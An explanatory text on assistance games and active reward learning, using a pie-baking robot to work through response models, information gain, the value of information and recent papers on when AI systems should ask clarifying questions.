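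Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a short-sighted rule does well. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything it has seen, and offers the action that suits goals with the largest total prior probability. Each refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability, so if the person's goal has prior probability p, the assistant makes at most log₂(1/p) wrong offers. With a thousand equally likely folders on a computer, it makes at most nine wrong offers before finding the right one. No method could do much better in general, because Fern and colleagues constructed cases in which any assistant makes at least half of log₂ |G| wrong offers on average, or about five for a thousand goals. If the person has exactly one acceptable action for each state and goal, the short-sighted rule is optimal.

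A refused offer works much like a question that gets the answer "no". It rules out some goals and leaves the physical world and the reward unchanged. The guarantee depends on refusals being harmless in this way, so it doesn't apply to a robot that has only one crust and might put apple in it.

Solving for both players' policies makes the problem even harder. In a general team problem, or decentralized POMDP, each player has private observations and must plan for everything the other may have seen. Such problems are NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for them take doubly exponential time. Assistance games do not have this complexity because the only private information is θ, which the human learns once, at the start.

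Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to reduce the game to a single-agent POMDP. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and Alice a rule that specifies her action for each possible value of θ. The coordinator's POMDP has |S| × |Θ| states, which is again 60 for the pie. The coordinator chooses Alice's policy, whereas in the assistance POMDP her policy is given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program a person to follow such a policy, but they suggest that it might help train people to be better teachers.

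The reduction keeps the number of states small but makes the number of actions very large. Alice can say one of three words or stay silent, so there are 4³ = 64 rules the coordinator could give her at each step. With twenty fillings and 21 things to say, there would be 21²⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁶. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this obstacle by using the human's full information.

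If we hold the robot's plan fixed, an Alice who wants cherry can find her best reply to it without working out what she would have said if she had wanted apple. So we only need to compare her four actions for each of the three fillings, which takes 12 comparisons instead of checking 64 rules. The larger case takes 420 comparisons. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the improvement exponential, but add that planning over beliefs still takes too long for a robot that has to respond in real time.

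A common shortcut, QMDP, plans as if all uncertainty will disappear after the present step. It is badly suited to deciding whether to ask a question. In Alice's kitchen, it gives adding apple a value of 5 and waiting a value of 10, because the robot assumes it will know the filling by the next step. Asking is also worth 10, minus any penalty for the question. If that penalty is above zero, the robot waits, repeats the calculation at the next step, and waits again. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which the assumption is correct and the robot has no need to ask, because the human's next action is enough to single out her goal.

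Assistance games can be hard to solve even without long-term planning. In the games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, each round consists of one human action and one assistant action, and θ can change between rounds. With N possible values of θ, m human actions and k assistant actions, there are mᴺ × kᵐ pairs of policies, or 10²⁰ when all three numbers are ten. The researchers' algorithms guarantee that, over many rounds, the players earn at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

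Ananthakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to actions having to earn reward and communicate at the same time. Communicative replies can remove this difficulty. If speaking doesn't affect the reward and Alice has a word for every value of θ, the best pair of policies is obviously for her to say what she wants and for the robot to do it.

The difficulty returns if she has too few words. With two words for three pies, she and the robot should reserve them for apple and blueberry, which earns 8 on average. But with ten words for a hundred dishes, there are about 17 trillion sets of ten dishes to choose from. If many dishes partly satisfy several tastes, the ten most popular may overlap too much to be the best set.

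### Assistance with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Earlier experiments with assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game in a version of the video game Minecraft. An assistant helps a person build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The parameter θ is the complete plan of the house, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ plausible plans. Only the person can see the plan. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes adds 1 to the reward, and each mistake subtracts 1.

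They first trained assistants with a fixed model of the human, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from rewards. This barely worked, because an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly places wrong blocks early in training, so it learns from the rewards mainly to build nothing. Part of the reward also depends on the human's moves, which makes it harder to tell which of the assistant's moves were good.

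AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It adapts AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess by searching through possible continuations of the game. Such a search requires predicting what will happen after each move and what reward it will bring, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden θ. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network that takes the history so far and produces four outputs: promising actions, the expected total reward, the human's likely next action, and the probability of each kind of block in each cell of the finished house. The last output is an approximate belief, with 11,000 probabilities (ten for each of 1,100 cells) instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ plans. The search uses these outputs to simulate what could follow each move.

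| Assistant | Share of house completed | Building actions by the human model | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The search mattered for learning a good policy, but the result hardly changed when Laidlaw and colleagues switched the search off after training and let the network act alone.

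An assistance POMDP is only as good as the human policy inside it, so Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of the human. Models that maximized reward built far too fast. One completed 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people completed 42%. Models that imitated recorded play predicted individual moves well but built too slowly, completing 18% at best. The model they chose combined imitation with search and completed 44%. When paired with this simulated human, AssistanceZero reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant they had trained to imitate an expert helper, much as developers train chatbots on written examples, reduced them only to 241. They did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to a game with a second player.

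The advantage also held with real people. Each participant built a house once for practice, then built the same house four more times in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

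The assistant asked no questions in any of this, because it has no action that sends a message. It can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, and it learns θ entirely from what the person does. In one case it built the walls too high, the person broke a single block, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others. Guessing carries little risk in this game, because a wrong block lowers the reward by 1 and removing it adds 1 back, so a corrected mistake loses only time.

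The experiment is therefore good evidence that approximate methods can handle a very large Θ, but it doesn't test whether an assistant trained this way would learn when to ask. Laidlaw and colleagues raise that possibility only as future work, where they propose an assistance game for chatbots in which every message is an action and θ describes the user's task. They expect that such an assistant would have an incentive to ask clarifying questions when the task is too complex for the user to explain in a message or two.

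## What an answer reveals about the reward

Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant learned about θ by watching a person build. A robot that asks questions learns from the answers, so it needs a model of how answers depend on θ. This response model gives P(a | q, θ), the probability that the human gives answer a to query q if her reward parameter is θ. In an assistance problem, the response model is the part of the human's policy that covers the states in which a question is awaiting an answer. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule as before, using P(a | q, θ) as the likelihood of the answer.

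In the earlier example, Alice always named the filling she wanted, so the robot knew her preference after one answer. Suppose instead that the robot asks "Apple?" over the noise of a mixer, and her answer is correct with probability 0.9.

| | Apple | Blueberry | Cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the question | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Belief after "yes" | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
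| Probability of "no" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Belief after "no" | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

For a "yes", the products of the first two rows are 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02. They add up to 0.5, and dividing each by that total gives the third row. Neither answer distinguishes blueberry from cherry, so their ratio stays at 3 to 2.

If the robot asks again, a second "yes" would raise the probability of apple to about 0.99, while a "no" would return the belief to where it started. Both results assume that errors in the two answers are independent. If Alice says "yes" twice because she thinks the robot is offering her an apple, the second answer adds no information.

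### How many bits an answer carries

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ).

Entropy is 0 bits when one value has probability 1, and log₂ n bits when n values are equally likely. The robot's first belief about the pie has an entropy of 1.485 bits. A "yes" lowers this to 0.566 bits and a "no" to 1.343. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected entropy after an answer is 0.954 bits. The information gain is the expected fall in entropy, 1.485 − 0.954, or about 0.53 bits. If Alice never made a mistake, the same question would have an information gain of exactly 1 bit.

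The gain is an average, so a single answer can leave the robot less certain than before. For instance, a contradictory "no" after a "yes" raises the entropy from 0.566 back to 1.485.

The same quantity can be written from the side of the answer:

information gain = H(a | q) − Σ b(θ) · H(a | q, θ).

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what Alice will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew θ. This remaining uncertainty comes only from her errors. For "Apple?" the terms are 1 and 0.469, and the difference is again 0.531.

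This form also limits how much information an answer can carry. The second term is never negative, and the first is largest when all the answers are equally likely, so the limit is the logarithm of the number of possible answers. This is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for a choice of three fillings. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) connects this limit with the thousands of comparisons that people may have to make before a program learns a reward function. Distinguishing the 10⁴⁰⁰ house plans in Laidlaw and colleagues' game by yes-or-no questions alone would take at least 1,329 questions, even with perfect answers and ideal questions.

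Most questions reveal less than the limit. "Cherry?" gives only 0.72 bits even if Alice never errs, because the robot already expects a "no". Repeating a question gives less information each time. With the mixer running, a second "Apple?" gives about 0.21 bits, whatever the first answer was. If the first answer was "no", asking "Blueberry?" instead would give 0.53 bits.

### Statements and comparisons

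An open question such as "Which filling?" lets Alice name the filling she wants, but the response model must then assign a probability to every word under every θ. If Alice's answer is correct with probability 0.9 and the two possible errors are equally likely, the question provides 0.94 bits of information on average, nearly twice as much as "Apple?". Hearing "cherry" raises the probability of cherry from 0.2 to 0.82. But "blueberry" sounds more like "cherry" than "apple" does, and a model that accounted for this similarity would leave more probability on blueberry.

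Many robots ask for comparisons instead, because people find it easier to pick the better of two options than to put a number on either. The usual response model for comparisons is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. When the human chooses between options A and B,

P(A | θ) = exp(β · R(A; θ)) ÷ [exp(β · R(A; θ)) + exp(β · R(B; θ))].

β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her error rate falls toward zero. Her accuracy depends on β times the difference in reward, so she makes more mistakes when the options are close. With β = 0.22, she picks a pie worth 10 over a pie worth 0 about 90% of the time.

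Suppose the robot asks Alice to choose between apple and blueberry. If she wants cherry, both are worth 0 to her and she picks at random. If she chooses apple, the robot's belief becomes 0.78 for apple, 0.05 for blueberry and 0.17 for cherry. On average, the question gives the robot about 0.41 bits of information, less than "Apple?" does, because Alice may want neither pie.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a justification for the formula. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Of all the probability distributions with that average, the noisily rational one has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions. The larger the average shortfall, the smaller β. This is a good reason to use the formula when we know nothing else, but it doesn't show that people choose this way.

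In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues let respondents answer "about equal" and include a parameter for the smallest difference people can notice. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which personalises vibration feedback, has users report how confident they are in each choice. Their confidence in a future answer is unknown, so the system assumes a standard noise level when it selects the next question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers two models of how people compare clips of behaviour: by the total reward within each clip ("partial return"), or by how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour ("regret"). The regret model seems closer to what happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where people apparently chose clips based on where the play was heading.

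### One model for many kinds of answer

Jeon and colleagues extend noisily rational choice well beyond comparisons. They treat almost anything a person does in response to a robot as a choice from a set of options C, even if nobody listed the options. A grounding function ψ maps each option c to robot behaviour, whose reward the robot can evaluate. The response model is then

P(c | θ) = exp(β · E[R(ψ(c); θ)]) ÷ Σ exp(β · E[R(ψ(c′); θ)]),

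where the sum runs over every c′ in C. They call a reply that fits this form a reward-rational choice.

| What Alice does | Options in the model | Robot behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two plans | The two plans | Carrying out that plan |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way of doing the task | Doing it the same way |
| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Every push she could have given | The planned movement, bent to pass through the new position |
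| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Says "Keep off the rug" | Every instruction she might have given | Any route that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Praises or scolds | Praise or scolding | What the robot did, or what she expected it to do |

Several of these replies are physical actions under the earlier definition, but the robot can learn from them with the same update. For example, when Alice switches the robot off, it learns that stopping is probably better than what it was about to do.

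The meaning of a reply can depend on C, the set of replies Alice could have given. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still all day. But if Alice had wanted the robot to stand still, she could have said so, and a robot that includes this alternative in C will conclude that she probably wanted something else. When nobody has listed the alternatives, the robot has to guess C, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions about θ.

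A common form for all replies also lets the robot decide which kind to ask for. Jeon and colleagues tested this in eight small grid worlds, using four for learning and four for evaluation, with 50 true rewards. At each step, their algorithm requested whichever reply would leave the fewest rewards still possible. Demonstrations were best at first, when many rewards were still possible, and comparisons were better later for distinguishing between similar rewards. Combining the two reached a lower loss than demonstrations alone and needed fewer steps than comparisons alone. The simulated human never made a mistake, which favors demonstrations in particular.

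### Instructions and descriptions

Alice can use language to say what she wants done or why she wants it. An instruction, such as "Make an apple pie", names an action, while a description, such as "I like sour fruit", gives information about the reward function. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares the two in a game about picking mushrooms. There are nine kinds of mushroom, and the value of each is the sum of the values of its features, such as being green or spotted. A guide who knows these values gives a tourist one piece of advice.

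A literal-minded tourist who hears "pick the spotted red one" does so if that mushroom is in the patch, and otherwise picks at random. A tourist who hears "blue is worth −2" rules out every reward function that disagrees, and can use the advice wherever something blue grows. If the tourist will visit H patches and the guide can see only the first, the value of the advice is

(1/H) · U_now + (1 − 1/H) · U_later,

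where U_now is the expected reward in the visible patch and U_later is the expected reward in an unknown one. In simulations, instructions achieved the highest possible average when H was 1. Descriptions did better on longer trips.

Sumers and colleagues analysed 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 participants, who mostly gave instructions when a tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit two or four. The form of an answer is therefore evidence about how widely it applies. A simulated listener that used this evidence earned an average of 0.94 in unknown patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took the words literally.

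Assuming a fixed horizon was riskier. A listener that always assumed a single patch earned 0.83. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, also simulated speakers who considered only the visible patch. Listeners that assumed a longer horizon inferred too much from the speakers' words and did worse than the literal listener. A household robot can make the same mistake if it hears "apple, please" and infers a lasting preference for apples.

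### What answers cannot settle

Some uncertainty about the reward remains however many answers the robot collects. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds.

Error-free comparisons, for example, reveal the order of Alice's preferences but not how much more she likes one pie than another. Let θ now record how much Alice likes each pie. Apple is worth 10 to her, blueberry 0, and cherry either 4 or 6. In both cases she picks apple over cherry and cherry over blueberry, so the robot can't learn which case it is in by asking her to choose between two pies. The difference matters when the robot has to choose between cherries and an unlabelled tin that is equally likely to contain apple or blueberry filling. The tin is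 worth 5 on average, so the robot should use the tin if cherry is worth 4 and the cherries if it is worth 6.

Alice's answers would tell the robot more if she sometimes made mistakes. With β = 0.22, she picks apple over cherry 79% of the time if cherry is worth 4, and 71% if it is worth 6. A robot that asked often enough could tell these two cases apart. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisily rational comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than perfect ones, because the error rate depends on how much better one option is. They warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. It would be more sensible to ask Alice whether she would rather have the cherry pie or gamble on the tin.

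Other ambiguities involve when the reward arrives. If a reward function is changed to give 3 extra points for making the crust and take them away at the end of the evening, every complete evening has the same total as before, so comparisons between complete evenings cannot reveal the change. This is an example of potential shaping, and it is harmless because the best policy stays the same. Comparisons between fragments of an evening would reveal this change, but they miss others. Under the partial return model, adding a constant to the reward of every step does not affect a comparison between two clips of equal length. That constant can matter a great deal if the robot decides when the task ends, because it may then gain by taking longer.

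An ambiguity that is harmless in one kitchen can also cause mistakes in another. Suppose Alice's instructions tell the robot only which action is better on average, and her oven burns one pie in ten. Baking is worth 9 on average if she values a good pie at 10 and a burnt one at 0, but also if she doesn't mind burnt pies and values both kinds at 9. Under both reward functions, baking beats buying a pie worth 7. If a new oven burns half the pies, baking is worth 5 under the first function and still 9 under the second, so only the second still favors baking. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data, if the environment changes in enough places, what the robot learned in the old one may not constrain the reward in the new one at all. The robot could resolve the ambiguity by asking Alice what she thinks of burnt pies, even before it has burned one.

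Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much harm the remaining ambiguity can do. Their feasible set contains every reward that fits all the answers. For each action, they find the largest loss that any reward in this set would produce, and they choose the action with the smallest such loss.

In the office-supplies example, θ can be anything from 0 to 1 before the person answers any questions. Making 50 of each item loses at most 40, which happens when the person wants only one kind and the robot could have made 90 of it. Making 90 of one kind can lose the full 90, so the robot should make 50 of each. Suppose the person then says she would rather have 50 of each than either 90 paperclips or 90 staples. If she never errs, θ must lie between 4/9 and 5/9. Infinitely many values remain, but 50 of each is the best choice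 under all of them, so the largest possible loss is zero.

A robot trying to learn θ exactly could go on to ask, "Would you rather have 90 paperclips or 90 staples?" The answer would halve the remaining interval, and would provide one bit of information if all the values in it were equally likely, but it would not change what the robot does.

### Choosing the question

Before 2019, volume removal was a popular method for selecting comparisons. It chooses the question whose answer should eliminate the most of the robot's belief. Its score is 1 − Σ P(a | q)², where P(a | q) is the probability the robot assigns to answer a if it asks question q. With two possible answers, the score is highest when the robot considers them equally likely, whatever the reason.

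| Question | Volume removal score | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Apple?", answers always correct | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "Apple?", answers 90% correct | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| "Cherry?", answers always correct | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| "Which of these two identical apple pies?" | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Bıyık and colleagues exposed the flaw in the last row by proving that a choice between identical options always gets the highest possible volume removal score, although the answer reveals nothing. They believed the method had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually got stuck on a more useful one. Even when the options differed, they could be very hard to tell apart, such as reaching for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

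Information gain avoids this because it subtracts the human's own uncertainty. It favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. Bıyık and colleagues compared it with volume removal on four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing an object into a basket, with 100 simulated users. The robot learned faster with information gain on all four. The users also gave fewer wrong answers than with volume removal, especially to the early questions, and slightly fewer than with random questions. Offering "about equal" as an answer reduced the errors further.

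In a follow-up study, 15 people answered questions on two of the simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People rated the information gain questions as significantly easier on every task. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The groups were small, but the study shows that the advantage doesn't depend entirely on simulated people whose answers follow the formula.

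Both methods pick one question at a time, because finding the best sequence is too hard to compute in general. Bıyık and colleagues gave a guarantee for this greedy approach. But a later paper that Bıyık co-authored, *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), reports that no guarantee is known for information gain when each question depends on the previous answers.

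Ellis and colleagues' main objection to information gain, which the office-supplies example illustrates, is that it counts every parameter equally, including those that have no effect on behaviour. They replace it with an alignment function f, which measures how similar two reward functions are in whatever respect matters for the task. For each possible question, the robot imagines each answer, updates its belief, draws two reward functions from the new belief and computes f for the pair. It asks the question with the highest expected value of f. If f measures whether two rewards rank behaviours the same way, the robot has nothing left to ask once all the remaining rewards give the same ranking. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the updated belief.

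The experiments tested three versions of f on problems where the robot learns in one setting and acts in another. In one, it asked about feeding tasks done with one type of arm and then had to control a different type. In another, it learned what counts as good writing from a Reddit forum about pets and applied this to a forum about philosophy. The new criterion beat information gain in all three experiments, by up to 85%. All the answers came from simulated users who followed the same noisily rational formula that the robot assumed, so the experiments are good evidence about how to select questions but don't test whether real people's answers would bring the same benefit.

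Later researchers still choose questions by information gain but have changed other parts of the process. Zhou and Biyik made it practical for neural-network reward functions, which have too many parameters for an exact belief. Their method tracks uncertainty along a few directions in parameter space and updates it after every answer. It needed no more comparisons than four competing methods and ran much faster. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) presents a method that creates better questions by designing new environments in which the options differ more usefully. With ten simulated users, its questions yielded more information over the first ten rounds than those of the other methods. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare pairs of medical outcomes. The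 method scores each question by what the answer reveals about the treatment effect of interest rather than about every parameter, much as Ellis and colleagues recommend.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot that starts with a misleading belief. Someone who demonstrates how to carry a cup of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. A robot that takes the demonstration literally may conclude that this distance doesn't matter, and then has to use its first questions to correct the error. The paper's method sorts the task's features before the robot asks anything. It keeps the belief about features that the person taught well, erases the belief about those she neglected, and assumes that irrelevant ones have almost no weight. Choosing questions by information gain then leads the robot to ask about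 the neglected features. In simulations, this improved the result by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%.

The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about and ask her to focus on that. The response model then assigns β = 0 to every other feature, as if she couldn't see it. In a study with 12 people, the corrected belief and the explanations each improved learning significantly, and they worked better together. The robot was given the correct sorting of features, which it would normally have to estimate. Participants found the questions easier with explanations but had no significant overall preference for them, and some disliked having to ignore the rest of the task. The simulations suggest that this objection was reasonable. When the person had neglected only one feature, explanations helped for the first few questions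 and then made the results worse, because answers based only on the distance from people do not reveal how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright.

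## What a question is worth

An answer can carry a full bit of information and still leave the robot's plan unchanged, as with the choice between 90 paperclips and 90 staples. To decide whether to ask, the robot has to estimate the value of information, which is the expected reward if it acts after hearing the answer minus the expected reward if it acts without it. This measure comes from decision theory. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) used it to decide whether an experiment is worth performing, and Ronald Howard treated it more generally in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

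Let r(d, θ) be the reward of a decision d, such as baking an apple pie. The best the robot can expect under belief b is

V(b) = max_d Σ b(θ) · r(d, θ).

If bₐ is the robot's belief after answer a, the value of question q is

VOI(q) = Σ P(a | q) · V(bₐ) − V(b),

where the sum runs over the possible answers.

For Alice's pie, V(b) is 5, because the robot bakes apple and is right half the time. If it asks "Which filling?" and she always names the pie she wants, it earns 10 whichever she names, so the question is worth 10 − 5 = 5. No question can be worth more, because this one already leads to the right pie every time. Decision theorists call this maximum the expected value of perfect information. The model in *Act or Clarify?* predicts that people ask for clarification when this value is large, that is, when acting on what they already know could fall far short of acting with full knowledge.

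"Apple?" is worth less. Half the time the answer is "yes", and the robot gets a reward of 10. After a "no", blueberry has a probability of 0.6, so the robot bakes blueberry and expects 6. The average is 8, so the question is worth 3. The answer to "Cherry?" is "yes" one time in five. After a "no", apple has a probability of 0.625, so the average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6.25 = 7 and the question is worth 2. When the mixer is running and Alice's answer to "Apple?" is correct 90% of the time, the robot expects 9 after a "yes" and 5.4 after a "no". The average is 7.2, so the question is then worth 2.2.

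### Bits and rewards

| Question | Information gain in bits | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| "Which filling?", answers always correct | 1.49 | 5 |
| "Apple?", answers always correct | 1.00 | 3 |
| "Blueberry?", answers always correct | 0.88 | 3 |
| "Cherry?", answers always correct | 0.72 | 2 |
| "Apple?", answers 90% correct | 0.53 | 2.2 |
| "Cherry?", answers 70% correct | 0.08 | 0 |
| "White or yellow paint for the house?" | 1.00 | 0 |

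For the last row, suppose θ also records what colour Alice would like her house, and the robot considers white and yellow equally likely. Her answer gives the robot one bit of information about θ, but the colour doesn't affect how much she would like any of the pies, so the answer is worth nothing tonight. It would be worth something if the robot were buying paint.

The two measures can differ even for questions about the pie. "Cherry?" in a quiet kitchen gives more bits than "Apple?" with the mixer running, but it is worth slightly less. If noise leaves only 70% of answers correct, "Cherry?" still gives a little information, but it is worth nothing. A "yes" raises the probability of cherry from 0.2 to 0.37, but apple is then at 0.39, so the robot bakes apple after either answer.

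Information gain also doesn't depend on the stakes. If the right pie were worth 1,000 instead of 10, every value in the last column would be a hundred times larger, but the information gain would stay the same. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the robot's only task is to learn θ and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it ends up assigning to the true θ.

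### Why the value is never negative

Suppose the robot decides in advance to ignore the answer and keep d*, the decision that was best before it asked. By Bayes' rule, P(a | q) · bₐ(θ) = P(a | q, θ) · b(θ). For each θ, the probabilities of the answers add up to 1, so the updated beliefs average out to the old one:

Σ P(a | q) · bₐ(θ) = b(θ).

If the robot keeps d* after every answer, its expected reward is therefore still V(b) on average. But after each answer it can choose the best decision for its new belief bₐ, so V(bₐ) is at least as high as the expected reward of d* under bₐ. The average of V(bₐ) is then at least V(b), so the value of information cannot be negative.

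*Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (Cohn, Singh and Durfee, 2014) gives the same proof in terms of convexity. Each decision's expected reward is linear in the belief, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex, or bowl-shaped. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over several points is at least its value at the average point. The value of information is zero if one decision is best after every answer, and positive otherwise.

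With the mixer running, for example, a robot that always bakes apple expects 9 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no", which averages 5. Switching to blueberry after a "no" raises the 1 to 5.4, a gain of 4.4. The answer is "no" half the time, so the average gain is 2.2, as shown in the table.

The proof requires the question to be communicative because it uses the same decisions and the same rewards r(d, θ) before and after the question. If the robot takes so long to ask that the crust burns half the time, the expected reward drops from 7.2 to 3.6, and asking is worse than baking apple at once. The proof also assumes that rewards are not discounted for delay. With γ = 0.9 and an answer that arrives two steps later, the 70% reliable "Cherry?" has a discounted expected reward of 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, compared with 5 for acting at once.

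The response model must also be correct, because the proof uses it to calculate both the updated beliefs and the probability of each answer. Suppose the robot assumes that 90% of answers to "Apple?" are correct when the true share is c. It bakes apple after a "yes" and blueberry after a "no", so it earns 10 × (0.5c + 0.3c) = 8c on average. If c is below 0.625, this is less than the 5 it could earn without asking. At c = 0.5, the robot earns 4 on average but still calculates that its question was worth 2.2.

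### The price of a question

If question q has a cost C(q), asking it before acting has an expected value of V(b) + VOI(q) − C(q), while acting at once has an expected value of V(b). The robot should therefore ask only if VOI(q) is greater than C(q), and should choose the question with the largest difference, which may not be the most informative one. Suppose Alice can answer "Apple?" with a nod, at a cost of 1, but has to stop the mixer to answer "Which filling?", at a cost of 3.5. If their VOIs are 3 and 5, the robot should ask "Apple?", because its net gain is 2 and that of "Which filling?" is 1.5.

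Many systems use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Such a threshold can be optimal if the question always reveals θ. Let p be the probability of the most likely filling and R the reward for the right pie. Acting earns pR and asking earns R − C, so the robot should ask if p is below 1 − C/R. With a cost of 1, the threshold is 0.9 for a pie worth 10 and 0.5 for a pie worth 2, so a threshold that suits one task can be badly wrong for another.

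Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Value of Information*, using large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model had to identify an animal or a disease by asking questions, predict which flight a traveller would prefer, or buy a product from an incomplete description. For each possible question, it estimated how likely each answer was and how good its decision would be afterwards. It asked the question with the largest estimated gain if that gain exceeded a fixed penalty for asking. This rule needed no tuning, and in 18 of 20 conditions it matched or beat the best of the competing methods, which included confidence thresholds that the researchers had tuned for each task and penalty. A well-chosen threshold sometimes did about as well, which fits the calculation above.

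The two exceptions occurred when the cost per question was high. In one series, the Gemini-2.5-Flash model played a mixture of animal games worth 1 and medical cases worth 10. At costs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 per question, the rule scored 8.64, 7.72 and 5.01, compared with 8.30, 6.88 and 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for the best alternative, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while a model that never asked scored 0. A robot with correct beliefs could not do worse on average than one that never asks, so the model must have overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues also found that its probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. Choosing the question with the highest estimated value tends to make such errors worse, because a question is more likely to be chosen if its value is overestimated.

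### When each answer is worthless alone

The rule for asking assumes that the robot acts right after the answer. Suppose Alice has a guest, and each of them independently wants a sweet or a savoury pie with probability 0.5. The robot has to roll out either one large crust, which earns 10 if their tastes match, or two small ones, which earn 10 if their tastes differ. The wrong choice earns 0. Without asking, the robot expects 5. If it asks only one of them, the other is still equally likely to agree or disagree, so it still expects 5. If it asks both, it can always choose correctly and earn 10. Each answer alone is therefore worth 0, but together they are worth 5.

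If each question reduces the reward by 1, a robot that looks only one step ahead expects to lose 1 by asking either person. It therefore asks neither and expects a reward of 5, although asking both would leave it with 8. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) similarly points out that a chatbot's question may be useful, even if it seems to have little value, because its answer makes a later question useful.

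A robot that has correct beliefs and reasons one step ahead never asks a question when acting at once would be better. If asking one question and then acting is better than acting at once, asking is at least as good when the robot may ask more, because it can always decline to. But the robot may stop asking too soon, or start with the wrong question. In a quiet kitchen, "Apple?" and "Blueberry?" are both worth 3. If each question reduces the reward by 1, a robot that starts with "Apple?" needs a second question half the time and ends with 8.5 on average, compared with 70% of the time and 8.3 if it starts with "Blueberry?". Information gain is higher for "Apple?", so a robot using it to choose would have made the better start.

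The complete solution is to give the robot's future questions a value too. With n questions left,

Wₙ(b) = max { V(b), max_q [ −C(q) + Σ P(a | q) · Wₙ₋₁(bₐ) ] },

and W₀(b) = V(b). The difficulty is the number of plans. A plan for five yes-or-no questions must specify 31 of them, one for each possible sequence of earlier answers, so ten candidate questions allow 10³¹ plans.

Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, tested how much one-step reasoning loses in practice. Their robot could ask which move a simulated operator would make at any position on a 441-cell grid, with 2,500 possible reward functions. One method chose the question with the highest one-step value, and another asked about the position where the operator's move was most uncertain. The value method chose the better first question at all four discount factors. It also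 did better over most sequences of five questions, but at γ = 0.99 the uncertainty method had overtaken it by the fourth question. At γ = 0.2, the uncertainty method was no better than asking at random, because it ignored that distant positions mattered little.

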